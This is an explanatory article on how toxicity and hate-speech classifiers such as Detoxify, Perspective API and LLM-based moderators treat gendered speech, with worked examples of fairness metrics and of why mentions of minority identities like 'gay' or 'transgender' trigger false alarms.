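# Bias in the automated classification of gendered online speech and its effects on transgender people and other minorities

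## How software classifies gendered speech online

A text classifier is a program that assigns writing to a category, such as hateful or not hateful. Social media companies and news sites use classifiers to find abuse in posts and reader comments, and social scientists use them on millions of archived messages to study how people treat one another. Much of this work concerns gender. Some of it looks for abuse, mainly misogyny (hostility toward women) and transphobia (hostility toward transgender people). Some tracks public discussion of gender, in which supporters and opponents of transgender people often use the same words. Some compares groups of users, for example to find out whether non-binary people write differently from men and women or receive more hostile replies.

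Most classifiers look for either toxicity or hate speech. Toxicity is rude or disrespectful language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a protected group, though datasets and platforms differ on exactly what counts. "Your recipe is garbage and so are you" is toxic but not hate speech. Hate speech can also use a stereotype or a joke without any rude words. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) call this implicit hate speech in *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial moderation services.

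### One post, from collection to action

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) searched a collection of 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who list non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles. They looked for tweets that Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier, had rated highly toxic even though they used words with a history as slurs in a friendly or neutral way. One tweet they took from the collection was "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker".

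Classifying speech starts with collecting it. A platform can check everything its users post, or only what other users report. Researchers need a rule for choosing posts, and that rule limits what they can find. For example, a search by pronouns misses everyone who lists none. *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025) sampled 100 videos with only pro-trans hashtags, 100 with only anti-trans hashtags and 100 with both, and two of its researchers labelled all 300 by hand.

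A trained classifier depends on the second step, labelling, in which annotators mark example texts according to written guidelines. Detoxify's examples come from three public competitions, for which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw supplied comments from Wikipedia and from Civil Comments, a commenting service for news sites. According to Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the documentation page for one version of Detoxify, up to ten annotators rated a comment as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say. Detoxify's makers write in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that some comments went to up to thousands of annotators.

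Other datasets use other labels. In a well-known early one by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, annotators marked 3,423 tweets, about a fifth of the total, as sexist. The dataset drew heavily on a few prolific users, so a program trained on it may learn to recognize their habits as well as their sexism. In another, by Davidson and colleagues, annotators marked 1,430 of 24,783 tweets as hate speech and 19,190 as offensive but not hate speech. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a comparison of 38 models, merges those two labels, as other recent work does. This raises the share of tweets labeled hateful from 6% to 83% without any new annotation.

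During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its output matches the annotators' labels as closely as possible. It does not use the written guidelines directly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier of this kind has to infer the rule from what the examples marked unsafe have in common. If "queer" appears mostly in comments that annotators marked toxic, the program comes to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity, which may well be what happened with the coworker tweet.

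Once trained, the program can score a new post, usually with a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that 90% of people would find the post toxic, or that the post is severely toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the scores of Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, track neither severity nor agreement among annotators. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike real discussions.

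Someone has to pick a threshold to turn a score into a decision. *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions* (Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2023) counted a tweet as highly toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.9. Many studies that use Perspective set the cutoff at 0.7. A tweet that scores 0.8 counts as toxic under the lower cutoff but not the higher one, and researchers often do not report which cutoff they used.

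In the last step, a platform may delete the post or hold it for a human moderator. Jigsaw's list of tools built on Perspective also includes software that gives people feedback as they type and a browser extension that lets readers choose how much toxicity they see. Researchers only count the classified posts, so the coworker tweet adds one to their total of toxic tweets by non-binary people.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and written policies

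The oldest tools are word lists, which flag any post that contains a listed term. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, compare them to a "find and replace" function and note that small changes in spelling defeat them. Word lists also cannot distinguish between uses of a word. A list flags both the coworker tweet and a threat if it includes "queer", and neither if it doesn't. Dorn and colleagues noted in 2024 that popular English lists of inappropriate language do not separate neutral from derogatory words for LGBTQ+ people. Word lists are still used, sometimes as a check on other tools. In the 2023 pronoun study, the researchers ran a list of profanities alongside Detoxify.

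The second family is fine-tuned classifiers. Developers take a language model such as BERT, which has already learned from large amounts of text how words are used in context, and train it further on labelled examples. One such classifier is Detoxify, which Laura Hanu built at the moderation company Unitary. It has three versions: "original" was trained on Wikipedia comments, "unbiased" on Civil Comments, and "multilingual" on both, in seven languages. For the "unbiased" version, the developers used extra labels recording which groups a comment mentions, so that they could measure and reduce false alarms on comments about those groups. They kept only the nine groups with more than 500 examples in the test data. These included male, female, and gay or lesbian, but not transgender. Unitary warns that a comment containing swearing or insults will probably be rated toxic whatever its tone, including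 when the author is joking at their own expense, and that this could disadvantage vulnerable minorities.

The third family consists of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A developer writes the rules in plain language and gives them to the model together with the post, a method Palla and colleagues named "policy-as-prompt". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Developers can change a rule by editing the policy, whereas a fine-tuned classifier would need new labels and new training. Researchers use this method too. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four language models for a label, a confidence score and a written reason for every test sentence. The written reasons are useful for an audit, but they may not describe how the model arrived at the label.

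This flexibility has drawbacks. Seemingly trivial changes to a prompt, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can change the output. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning over every post on a platform takes a lot of time and computing power. In some areas the company therefore combines different kinds of classifier, running small, fast ones first and passing only the posts they flag to a reasoning model.

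Language models trained specifically for moderation fall between the second and third families. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares four of these models, which differ in how much an outsider can inspect. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy and returns the probability that a text violates it. Meta's Llama Guard 3 marks a text as safe or unsafe and names one of 14 hazard categories. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, reports whether a request is harmful but not which rule it breaks. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation gives a score for each category, but outsiders cannot see the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable content.

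### Counting the errors

Suppose annotators have read 100 posts and judged 20 of them hateful. A classifier then flags 24.

| | Hateful (20 posts) | Harmless (80 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (24 posts) | 16 true positives | 8 false positives |
| Not flagged (76 posts) | 4 false negatives | 72 true negatives |

A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a hateful post that it misses. On a platform, false positives silence people and false negatives leave them exposed to abuse. Hartmann and colleagues call these results over-moderation and under-moderation.

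Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. F1 combines the two into one number that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Plain accuracy is less informative because a program that never flagged anything would classify 80 out of 100 posts correctly, compared with the classifier's 88. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on hateful posts (80%) and harmless posts (90%), which gives 85%.

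Raising the threshold usually removes some of the 8 false positives and adds to the 4 false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Precision also depends heavily on how common hate speech is. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, ran on 10,000 posts of which only 100 were hateful, it would catch 80 of those but also flag 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so precision would fall from 67% to about 7%. A tool can therefore do well on a balanced test set and still produce mostly false alarms on a real platform.

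Everything in the table depends on the annotators' judgment in its top row. The table also doesn't show who wrote the 8 posts. If transgender people wrote most of them, the classifier has a problem that only measures of group fairness, not these figures, would detect.

### Whose gender?

Definitions of gender terms vary between studies. In their 2024 paper, Dorn and colleagues use "transgender" for anyone whose gender identity differs from the one commonly associated with their sex. They use "non-binary" for anyone who is neither exclusively a man nor exclusively a woman, including people who identify as both or whose identity changes over time. "Gender-queer" is their umbrella term for everyone whose gender falls outside social norms, including both of these groups. The 2023 study defines "non-binary" more narrowly, as anyone who identifies as neither a man nor a woman. Read strictly, this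 definition excludes people who identify as both.

Identity can enter an analysis through a text's subject, its target, its author, or a variable that researchers infer. The coworker tweet is about queer people and has no target, because it attacks nobody. Its author lists non-binary pronouns, from which the researchers inferred the variable "non-binary user."

Counting toxic tweets by group can easily make the targets of abuse look like its source. One of the tweets that Detoxify scored highest in the 2023 study, at 0.998, is by someone who reports having just received a death threat and quotes the slurs in it. A count by group would attribute this toxicity to the author's own group, although the author was the target of the abuse.

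Researchers can test how a classifier treats different targets by changing only the group named in a sentence. Wang and Song used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test suite, each with otherwise identical versions for seven groups, including women and trans people. If a classifier flags six versions of a sentence but not the seventh, only the name of the group can explain the difference.

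Studying authors is harder because a text alone rarely proves who wrote it. In 2024 Dorn and colleagues had gender-queer annotators judge each text twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur refers to (in-group) and once assuming the author did not (out-group). The same sentence can thus be harmless or harmful depending on whether its author belongs to that group, which the sentence itself does not show.

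Inferring users' gender also introduces errors. For the 2023 study, researchers sorted 4,051 Twitter users into eight groups by the pronouns in their profiles, such as "she", "he/they" and "they/xe", and collected almost 3.9 million of their tweets. They treated "she/they" and "they/she" as the same, and they acknowledge that pronouns are a proxy for gender and do not establish it. For example, a woman may list "she/they", and many non-binary people list no pronouns.

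### Who uses these tools, and what is replacing Perspective

Perspective API was the standard tool for most of the past decade. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and offered it for free. It scores a short text for toxicity and five related attributes (severe toxicity, threat, insult, profanity and identity attack) in 18 languages. The score does not depend on who is speaking to whom, and it is based on only the first 501 characters. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times, Vox Media and the commenting company OpenWeb built it into their comment systems.

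Researchers also relied heavily on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for judging other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to filter language models' training data. The remaining 18 are critiques of the tool. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used Perspective to test their models' output and cut harmful training data. Detoxify is also used in social science and in research on queer language, according to *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang.

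Perspective goes offline after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it offers users no direct help with moving elsewhere. After the shutdown, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to recompute the scores in a decade of published research. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, people who asked what to do next were advised to use general-purpose language models. Hartmann and colleagues want a tool with a fixed version and a clearly stated definition of what it measures, and none of the available substitutes meets both requirements. OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen set categories, but the model can change while its name stays the same. Models that take a written policy leave the definition to whoever writes the prompt.

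The largest platforms are moving the same way. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use advanced AI for more content enforcement and rely less on outside contractors, while people would still make the most complex and consequential decisions. The new tools run on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, Meta aimed to replace more than 90% of review work for some formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

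Whether this works is disputed. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and an understanding of a community's values, none of which a prompt supplies. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees told the Guardian the new systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave alone. Meta responded that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. The company did not break down these averages by the group that a post mentions or attacks.

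## How unequal treatment is defined and measured

An average error rate, like the ones Meta published, does not show which groups the errors affect. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts overall might wrongly flag 1% of most posts and 20% of those that mention transgender people. Researchers look for such gaps by computing results separately for each group. They have to choose whether to group posts by subject, target or author, and which measure should be equal across groups. Several measures are reasonable, but they often conflict.

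Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 posts that mention group A and 1,000 that mention group B. Half of the posts that mention A are toxic, compared with a tenth of those that mention B. For both sets of posts, the classifier catches 80% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 500 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 500 | 900 |
| True positives | 400 | 80 |
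| False positives | 50 | 90 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 89% | 47% |
| Share of all posts flagged | 45% | 17% |

Whether this classifier treats the two groups equally depends on which row one reads.

### Equal error rates

By the standard known as equalized odds, it does. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, require the verdict to be independent of the group once the correct label is known:

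P(flagged | toxic, group A) = P(flagged | toxic, group B)

P(flagged | harmless, group A) = P(flagged | harmless, group B)

The upper line requires equal recall, and therefore equal false negative rates. The lower line requires equal false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who deserve the favorable outcome, such as loan applicants who would repay. In moderation, what this standard requires depends on whose outcome is at stake. It means equal false positive rates for people who write harmless posts and equal recall for people under attack.

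They proposed both standards as replacements for demographic parity, also called statistical parity, which requires the classifier to flag the same share of posts in each group. The classifier in the example fails this test because it flags 45% of posts in one group and 17% in the other. A perfect classifier would also fail, because it would flag 50% and 10%. A platform could pass the test by flagging the right posts in one group and an equal share of posts at random in the other.

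Toxicity researchers often compress the gaps into a single number. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) lists the false positive equality difference, which adds up the gaps for every identity term t on a list:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR of texts containing t|

The false negative equality difference does the same for false negative rates. Because the sum ignores direction, a classifier that flags too many texts containing "gay" can get the same result as one that flags too few. The sum also grows with the length of the list, so figures from studies with different lists are not comparable.

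A classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still perform badly, as one that flags nothing does. Unequal error rates also do not prove unequal treatment, because a classifier that applies the same rule to everyone will make more errors on a group whose sample contains more borderline cases. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of groups assumes equally difficult samples and correct labels. Differences in the samples affected one of the models that Wang and Song tested, which had a high false positive rate on sentences about Black people largely because the test suite included reclaimed slurs for some groups only.

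Hardt and colleagues call their measure "oblivious" because it uses only the group, the correct label and the classifier's decision, and not the text. Suppose one classifier treats the word "lesbian" as a sign of abuse, and another responds only to swearing, which is more common in harmless posts about lesbians than in other harmless posts. Both could produce the same table of errors, even though most people would judge them differently. Hardt and colleagues prove that no oblivious measure can always distinguish such cases, however much data is available.

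### Equal precision and calibrated scores

In the example, a moderator who reads the flagged posts would find that one in nine about group A is a false alarm, compared with more than half of those about group B. The example therefore lacks predictive parity, Chouldechova's (2017) term in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* for equal precision across groups.

Calibration is the corresponding requirement for scores. Under Chouldechova's definition, posts with the same score are equally likely to be toxic whichever group they concern. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires the score to equal that likelihood, so that in every group, 70% of the posts with a score of 0.7 are toxic.

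Calibrated scores can still produce unequal precision. Suppose the cutoff is 0.7, all flagged posts about group A score 0.95, and all flagged posts about group B score 0.75. If the scores are calibrated in the strict sense, precision is 95% for A and 75% for B.

It is also easy to make a score that is calibrated but useless. The review *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) warns that a score can appear calibrated because its designers ignored information about a group. In the dataset released with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), annotators marked 21% of the comments mentioning transgender people as toxic. A toxicity classifier that gave every such comment a score of 0.21 would be calibrated for this group, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it would let through every attack.

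### Why the criteria conflict

The best-known dispute over these standards concerned COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected. If p is the share of a group that really belongs in the flagged category, then

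FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If precision is equal across two groups but the base rate (p) differs, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. In the COMPAS data, p was the recidivism rate, which was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

By the same formula, raising group B's precision to group A's 89% while keeping recall at 80% would require the classifier to wrongly flag only 10 of group B's 900 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 1.1%. A harmless post about group A would then be nine times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one about group B. Lowering group A's precision to 47% instead would mean flagging 450 of its 500 harmless posts. If the false positive rate stays at 10% for both groups, adjusting recall cannot raise group B's precision to 89%, because recall would have to be 720%. Precision, recall and false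 positive rates can all be equal across the groups if both have the same share of toxic posts, or if the classifier never flags a harmless one.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, with no threshold involved. They ask for calibration in the strict sense, the same average score for toxic posts in both groups, and the same average score for harmless posts in both groups. Call these averages x and y. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its share of toxic posts, p, so

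p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, and therefore y = (1 − x) · p / (1 − p)

For group A, where p is 0.5, this gives y = 1 − x. For group B, where p is 0.1, it gives y = (1 − x) / 9. Both equations can hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means prediction is perfect. Without perfect prediction, all three conditions can be met only if both groups have the same p. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three only when prediction is close to perfect or the groups' shares are close to equal.

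Neither exception fits toxicity data. Borkan and colleagues report that annotators marked 8% of 1.8 million online comments as toxic, but 14% of those that mentioned women, 21% of those that mentioned transgender people and 28% of those that mentioned gay people. The annotators may have been too quick to mark comments on some topics as toxic. Even so, a classifier evaluated on these labels cannot meet all the criteria at once, no matter how it is trained.

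Someone therefore has to choose between predictive parity and equal error rates. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that this is a choice between values, and that presenting it as mathematics hides it from the people the system affects most. Under predictive parity, a flagged post is equally likely to be a real violation whichever group its author belongs to. Equal error rates mean that every group has the same share of its acceptable posts wrongly flagged and the same share of its violations missed. If a platform deletes posts automatically, equal error rates seem more important, because wrongful deletions harm authors who did nothing wrong. If moderators read every flagged post before the platform acts on it, low precision mostly wastes their time.

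### Comparing scores without a threshold

Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw built their measures on ROC-AUC (AUC for short) because users of a scoring service set their own thresholds. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that every toxic text scores higher than every harmless one, while random scores would give 0.5.

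One way to measure unequal treatment is to draw the toxic and harmless texts from different sets. The "subgroup" is the set of texts that mention a given group, and the "background" is the rest.

| Measure | Toxic texts from | Harmless texts from | A low value points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | subgroup | subgroup | poor separation within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | background | subgroup | false positives for the group |
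| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | subgroup | background | false negatives for the group |

In a hypothetical test set of eight texts, the harmless background texts score 0.1 and 0.3 and the toxic ones 0.6 and 0.8. The harmless subgroup texts score 0.5 and 0.7 and the toxic ones 0.9 and 0.95. Subgroup AUC is 1 because every toxic subgroup text outscores every harmless one. BNSP AUC is also 1. BPSN AUC is 0.75 because, in one of the four pairs of a harmless subgroup text and a toxic background text, the harmless text scores higher (0.7 against 0.6). No threshold classifies all eight texts correctly. A cutoff of 0.55 flags the harmless text at 0.7, and a cutoff of 0.75 misses the toxic text at 0.6.

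Unlike precision, these measures do not depend on how common toxic texts are in each group. But a high AUC shows only that a good threshold exists, and a platform may be using a different one. Scores for a group can also be too high without changing the order of toxic and harmless texts. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap, which compares texts with the same label:

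AEG = 1/2 − P(a background text scores higher than a subgroup text)

The Average Equality Gap compares the scores a classifier gives to texts that mention a group with those it gives to other texts with the same label, harmless or toxic. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means that texts about the group tend to score higher. "Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification" used simple artificial sentences to test a version of Perspective that Jigsaw had retrained to reduce bias. For "transgender", the BPSN AUC was 0.99, meaning that harmless sentences with the word almost always scored lower than toxic sentences without it. But the gap for harmless sentences was 0.32, so a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a harmless sentence without it about 82% of the time. Whether this difference causes errors depends on the score above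 which a sentence is classified as toxic.

Even the full set of five measures can miss unequal treatment. In one of the paper's simulations, a group's scores were spread much more widely than the background scores, but they had the same centers, and the scores for toxic and harmless texts did not overlap. None of the measures detected the difference, although a badly placed threshold would produce more errors for that group.

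### The trouble with pinned AUC

The Jigsaw team had earlier used a single measure, pinned AUC. It mixes texts about a group with an equally large random sample of the whole test set and computes one AUC for the mixture. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) explains why the team no longer trusted the result.

Pinned AUC is a weighted average of the three AUCs in the table and a fourth for the background alone. The weights depend on how many toxic and harmless texts each part contains. To show the effect, the researchers took a test set with 1,514 sentences containing "gay", half of them toxic, and randomly deleted half of the harmless ones. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The pinned AUC of Perspective's first model for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed. By the team's formula, the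 deletion cuts the weight of BPSN AUC, where this model's bias was worst, from 25% to about 17%.

A balanced test set prevents this distortion. Hartmann and colleagues used pinned AUC on balanced data in their 2025 audit and called it the most reliable threshold-free option despite its known limits. But pinned AUC still averages four components, so an audit that reports only pinned AUC can miss a severe bias toward false positives. On the original, balanced sentences, Perspective's first model had a pinned AUC of 0.85 for "homosexual", although its BPSN AUC for the word was 0.43, which means that harmless sentences with the word scored higher than toxic background sentences more often than not. The other three components were close to 1, which raised the average.

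### Swapping the identity term

All the measures so far compare different texts, so a gap may reflect the texts and not the treatment of the group. A counterfactual test avoids this by changing only the identity term. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call a classifier fair in this sense if no swap changes the score by more than a chosen tolerance. They measure departures with the counterfactual token fairness gap. For a text x with score f(x), it is the average over all swapped versions x′ of

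|f(x) − f(x′)|

The classifier they trained as a baseline gave these scores:

| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 |

With these five versions alone, the gap is 0.78 for the sentence about gay people and 0.42 for the one about straight people. The second gap is large even though a score of 0.02 is correct for that sentence. The gap shows that the classifier treats the versions differently, but not which version it gets wrong.

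It also measures scores rather than errors. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misclassifies only the sentence about gay people. The sentence about Muslims scores 0.44 higher than the one about straight people but stays below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, it would be a second false positive. Conversely, at a threshold of 0.5, a change of only 0.02, from 0.49 to 0.51, changes the classification.

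Averages over many sentences are even harder to interpret. Hartmann and colleagues subtract the score of the minority version of a sentence from that of the majority version, and report a mean of −0.24 for terms for gay people. That could mean that every minority version scored 0.24 higher, perhaps without crossing any threshold and so without causing errors, or that a quarter of them scored nearly 1 instead of nearly 0, which would cause many errors. To show misclassification, a study has to report how many sentences were classified wrongly.

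Posts by non-binary people could have a higher average toxicity score than posts by men because more of them are toxic or because the classifier scores the harmless ones too high. Kleinberg and colleagues separate these possibilities by comparing average scores only among posts with the same correct label. Even if those averages differ, a post is misclassified only when its score falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

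Swap tests and equalized odds can also give opposite results. Suppose gay people appear in a test set only in posts about weddings, and straight people only in posts about football. A classifier could judge all of those posts correctly, which would satisfy equalized odds, and still fail a swap test. A classifier that flags everything, however, passes every swap test.

### When a swap changes the meaning

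One definition of equal treatment requires a classifier to give a sentence the same label when one identity term is swapped for another. This is reasonable for "Some people are gay" but not for "That's so gay", an example that Garg and colleagues discuss. People often use that phrase as an insult, and nobody uses "That's so straight" in the same way. If one sentence is toxic and the other is harmless, requiring the same label for both forces the classifier to be wrong about one of them.

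Such pairs, which Garg and colleagues call asymmetric counterfactuals, are not rare. When the researchers trained a classifier to give swapped versions nearly equal scores, it missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the baseline had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterpart. Attacks on transgender people provide many more examples. "Trans women are men" denies a group's identity, while "Cis women are men", about women who are not transgender, is just confusing. Other swaps produce nonsense, as when "Go straight home" becomes "Go gay home".

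One sensible approach limits the test to sentences where swapping one group for another should make no difference. Garg and colleagues focused on harmless comments of at most ten words or word fragments, reasoning that a harmless sentence about one group usually stays harmless when it names another. They admit exceptions, such as "black power" and "white power", which are not equivalent. Hartmann and colleagues used 34 pairs of neutral terms and mostly short, explicit statements.

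The restriction makes the results more trustworthy but less representative. In HateXplain, a dataset of real posts that Hartmann and colleagues used, annotators had labeled 85% of the sentences containing the study's minority terms as hateful, so few harmless ones were left to test. Swap tests are also of little use for studying stereotypes, reclaimed slurs and in-jokes, because these exist for particular groups and have no equivalent for others. A classifier can therefore pass a well-designed swap test and still misjudge much of what a community writes.

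### Comparing a group with the others on the same sentence

Wang and Song use swaps to count errors directly. For each template t, such as "I really can't stand [group] like you", and each group g, the error e is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. The excess error of group g is

Δ(g) = average over all templates t of [ e(t, g) − mean of e(t, h) over the six other groups h ]

For each template, the classifier's error on the version about women counts as 1, and the share of the other six versions it gets wrong is subtracted. A hateful template therefore adds 1 to the sum for women if the classifier misses only the version about women, 0.5 if it also misses three of the others, and 0 if it misses all seven. If it misses only the version about trans people, the template adds −1/6. The researchers calculate the measure separately for 325 hateful templates, which gives an excess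 false negative rate, and for 96 harmless ones, which gives an excess false positive rate. They found that two of four language models missed more hate against women than identical hate against the other groups.

Unlike the score gap, the excess false positive rate controls for differences in wording and counts wrong classifications. However, it only compares seven groups with one another: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. If a classifier flagged every harmless sentence that named any of these groups, the excess rate would be zero for all seven. Detecting that problem would require versions of the sentences about other groups, such as straight people or men. The measure also excludes templates that do not exist for every group. HateCheck, the suite from which the templates come, has 132 of these, including 81 with reclaimed slurs, so a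 low excess false positive rate does not show that a classifier handles reclaimed language well.

### Measuring the same thing in every group

An older question from psychology and the social sciences underlies all these measures: does an instrument measure the same thing in every group? Jacobs and Wallach give the example of self-reported heights on dating websites. Both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so anyone who compared the reported averages would overestimate the real difference between the sexes.

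Toxicity is hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Jacobs and Wallach call such a concept a construct, and they call the procedure that turns it into numbers, such as toxicity scoring, its operationalization. They argue that many harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization.

Psychologists call the requirement of a consistent match across groups measurement invariance. In symbols,

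P(score | true toxicity, group) = P(score | true toxicity)

Measurement invariance has the same form as equalized odds, but with true toxicity in place of the annotators' label. If annotators mark many harmless posts about transgender people as toxic and a classifier copies their labels exactly, the classifier satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors against those labels in any group. It still violates measurement invariance because it applies a stricter standard to posts about transgender people.

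*Position* (2025), a paper criticizing the use of human psychological tests on AI models, describes invariance with a simple model, which for toxicity would read

score = a + b × true toxicity + noise

Full invariance requires the intercept a, the slope b and the noise to be the same in every group. A weaker form requires only the same b. If a is 0.1 higher for posts by non-binary users, a researcher can still test whether those users became ruder over a year, because the extra 0.1 cancels out, but cannot conclude that they are ruder than men. If b also differs, changes over time are not comparable between groups.

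Researchers cannot observe true toxicity, so they have to test for invariance indirectly. A common shortcut is to check whether two tools agree. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this gives false reassurance if the tools share a flaw. Detoxify was trained on comments from Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, so agreement between the two tools is weak evidence that either is right. A more informative test is whether scores vary with something that should not affect them, such as the topic of a harmless post.

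The choice of groups can also hide a violation. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) notes that even with full demographic data, it is rarely obvious which characteristic or combination of characteristics defines the groups that an instrument treats differently. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, the mean score difference was −0.24 for gay people but only −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label, so an audit that used only the broader label would have missed most of the effect.

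Swap tests come closest to testing invariance directly, since two sentences that differ only in a neutral identity term should be equally toxic. They can show whether a classifier treats the groups mentioned in a sentence equally, but not whether it treats authors equally. A classifier that receives only the text gives it the same score regardless of the author, so it passes any test that changes only the author, even when the correct score depends on who wrote the text.

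## When naming a minority group triggers a false alarm

The classifier that Garg and colleagues trained rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as harmless. This is an example of identity-term bias, a classifier's tendency to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of abuse.

### How a classifier learns that "gay" is toxic

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) at Jigsaw traced the bias to the training data in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Annotators had labeled each comment as toxic or not. A neural network trained on these labels gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, the word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

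What matters for a classifier is the reverse probability, that a comment is toxic given that it contains the word. Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay")

In a test set that the researchers sampled from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, the result is

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

About 640 training comments contained "gay", of which about 370 were toxic and 270 harmless. A program that labeled all of them toxic based on that word alone would be right more often than wrong.

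The same calculation gives very different results for other words:

| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
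| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The estimates for the rarer words are rough. Only about 26 comments contained "transgender", and about five of those were toxic.

During training, toxic comments containing "gay" push the network's scores for texts with that word up, and harmless ones push them down. The word hardly affects the score of a comment full of insults, because the insults alone would produce a high score. But "I am a gay man" contains no other strong evidence, so its score depends mostly on "gay". The sentence is also short, and toxic comments on the talk pages tended to be shorter than harmless ones.

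The network could take context into account, but Dixon and colleagues explain that it had too few examples to learn to tell an insult from a self-description. If it had wrongly flagged all 270 harmless comments containing "gay", its accuracy on the training data would have fallen by only 0.2 percentage points, so training would have done little to correct the error.

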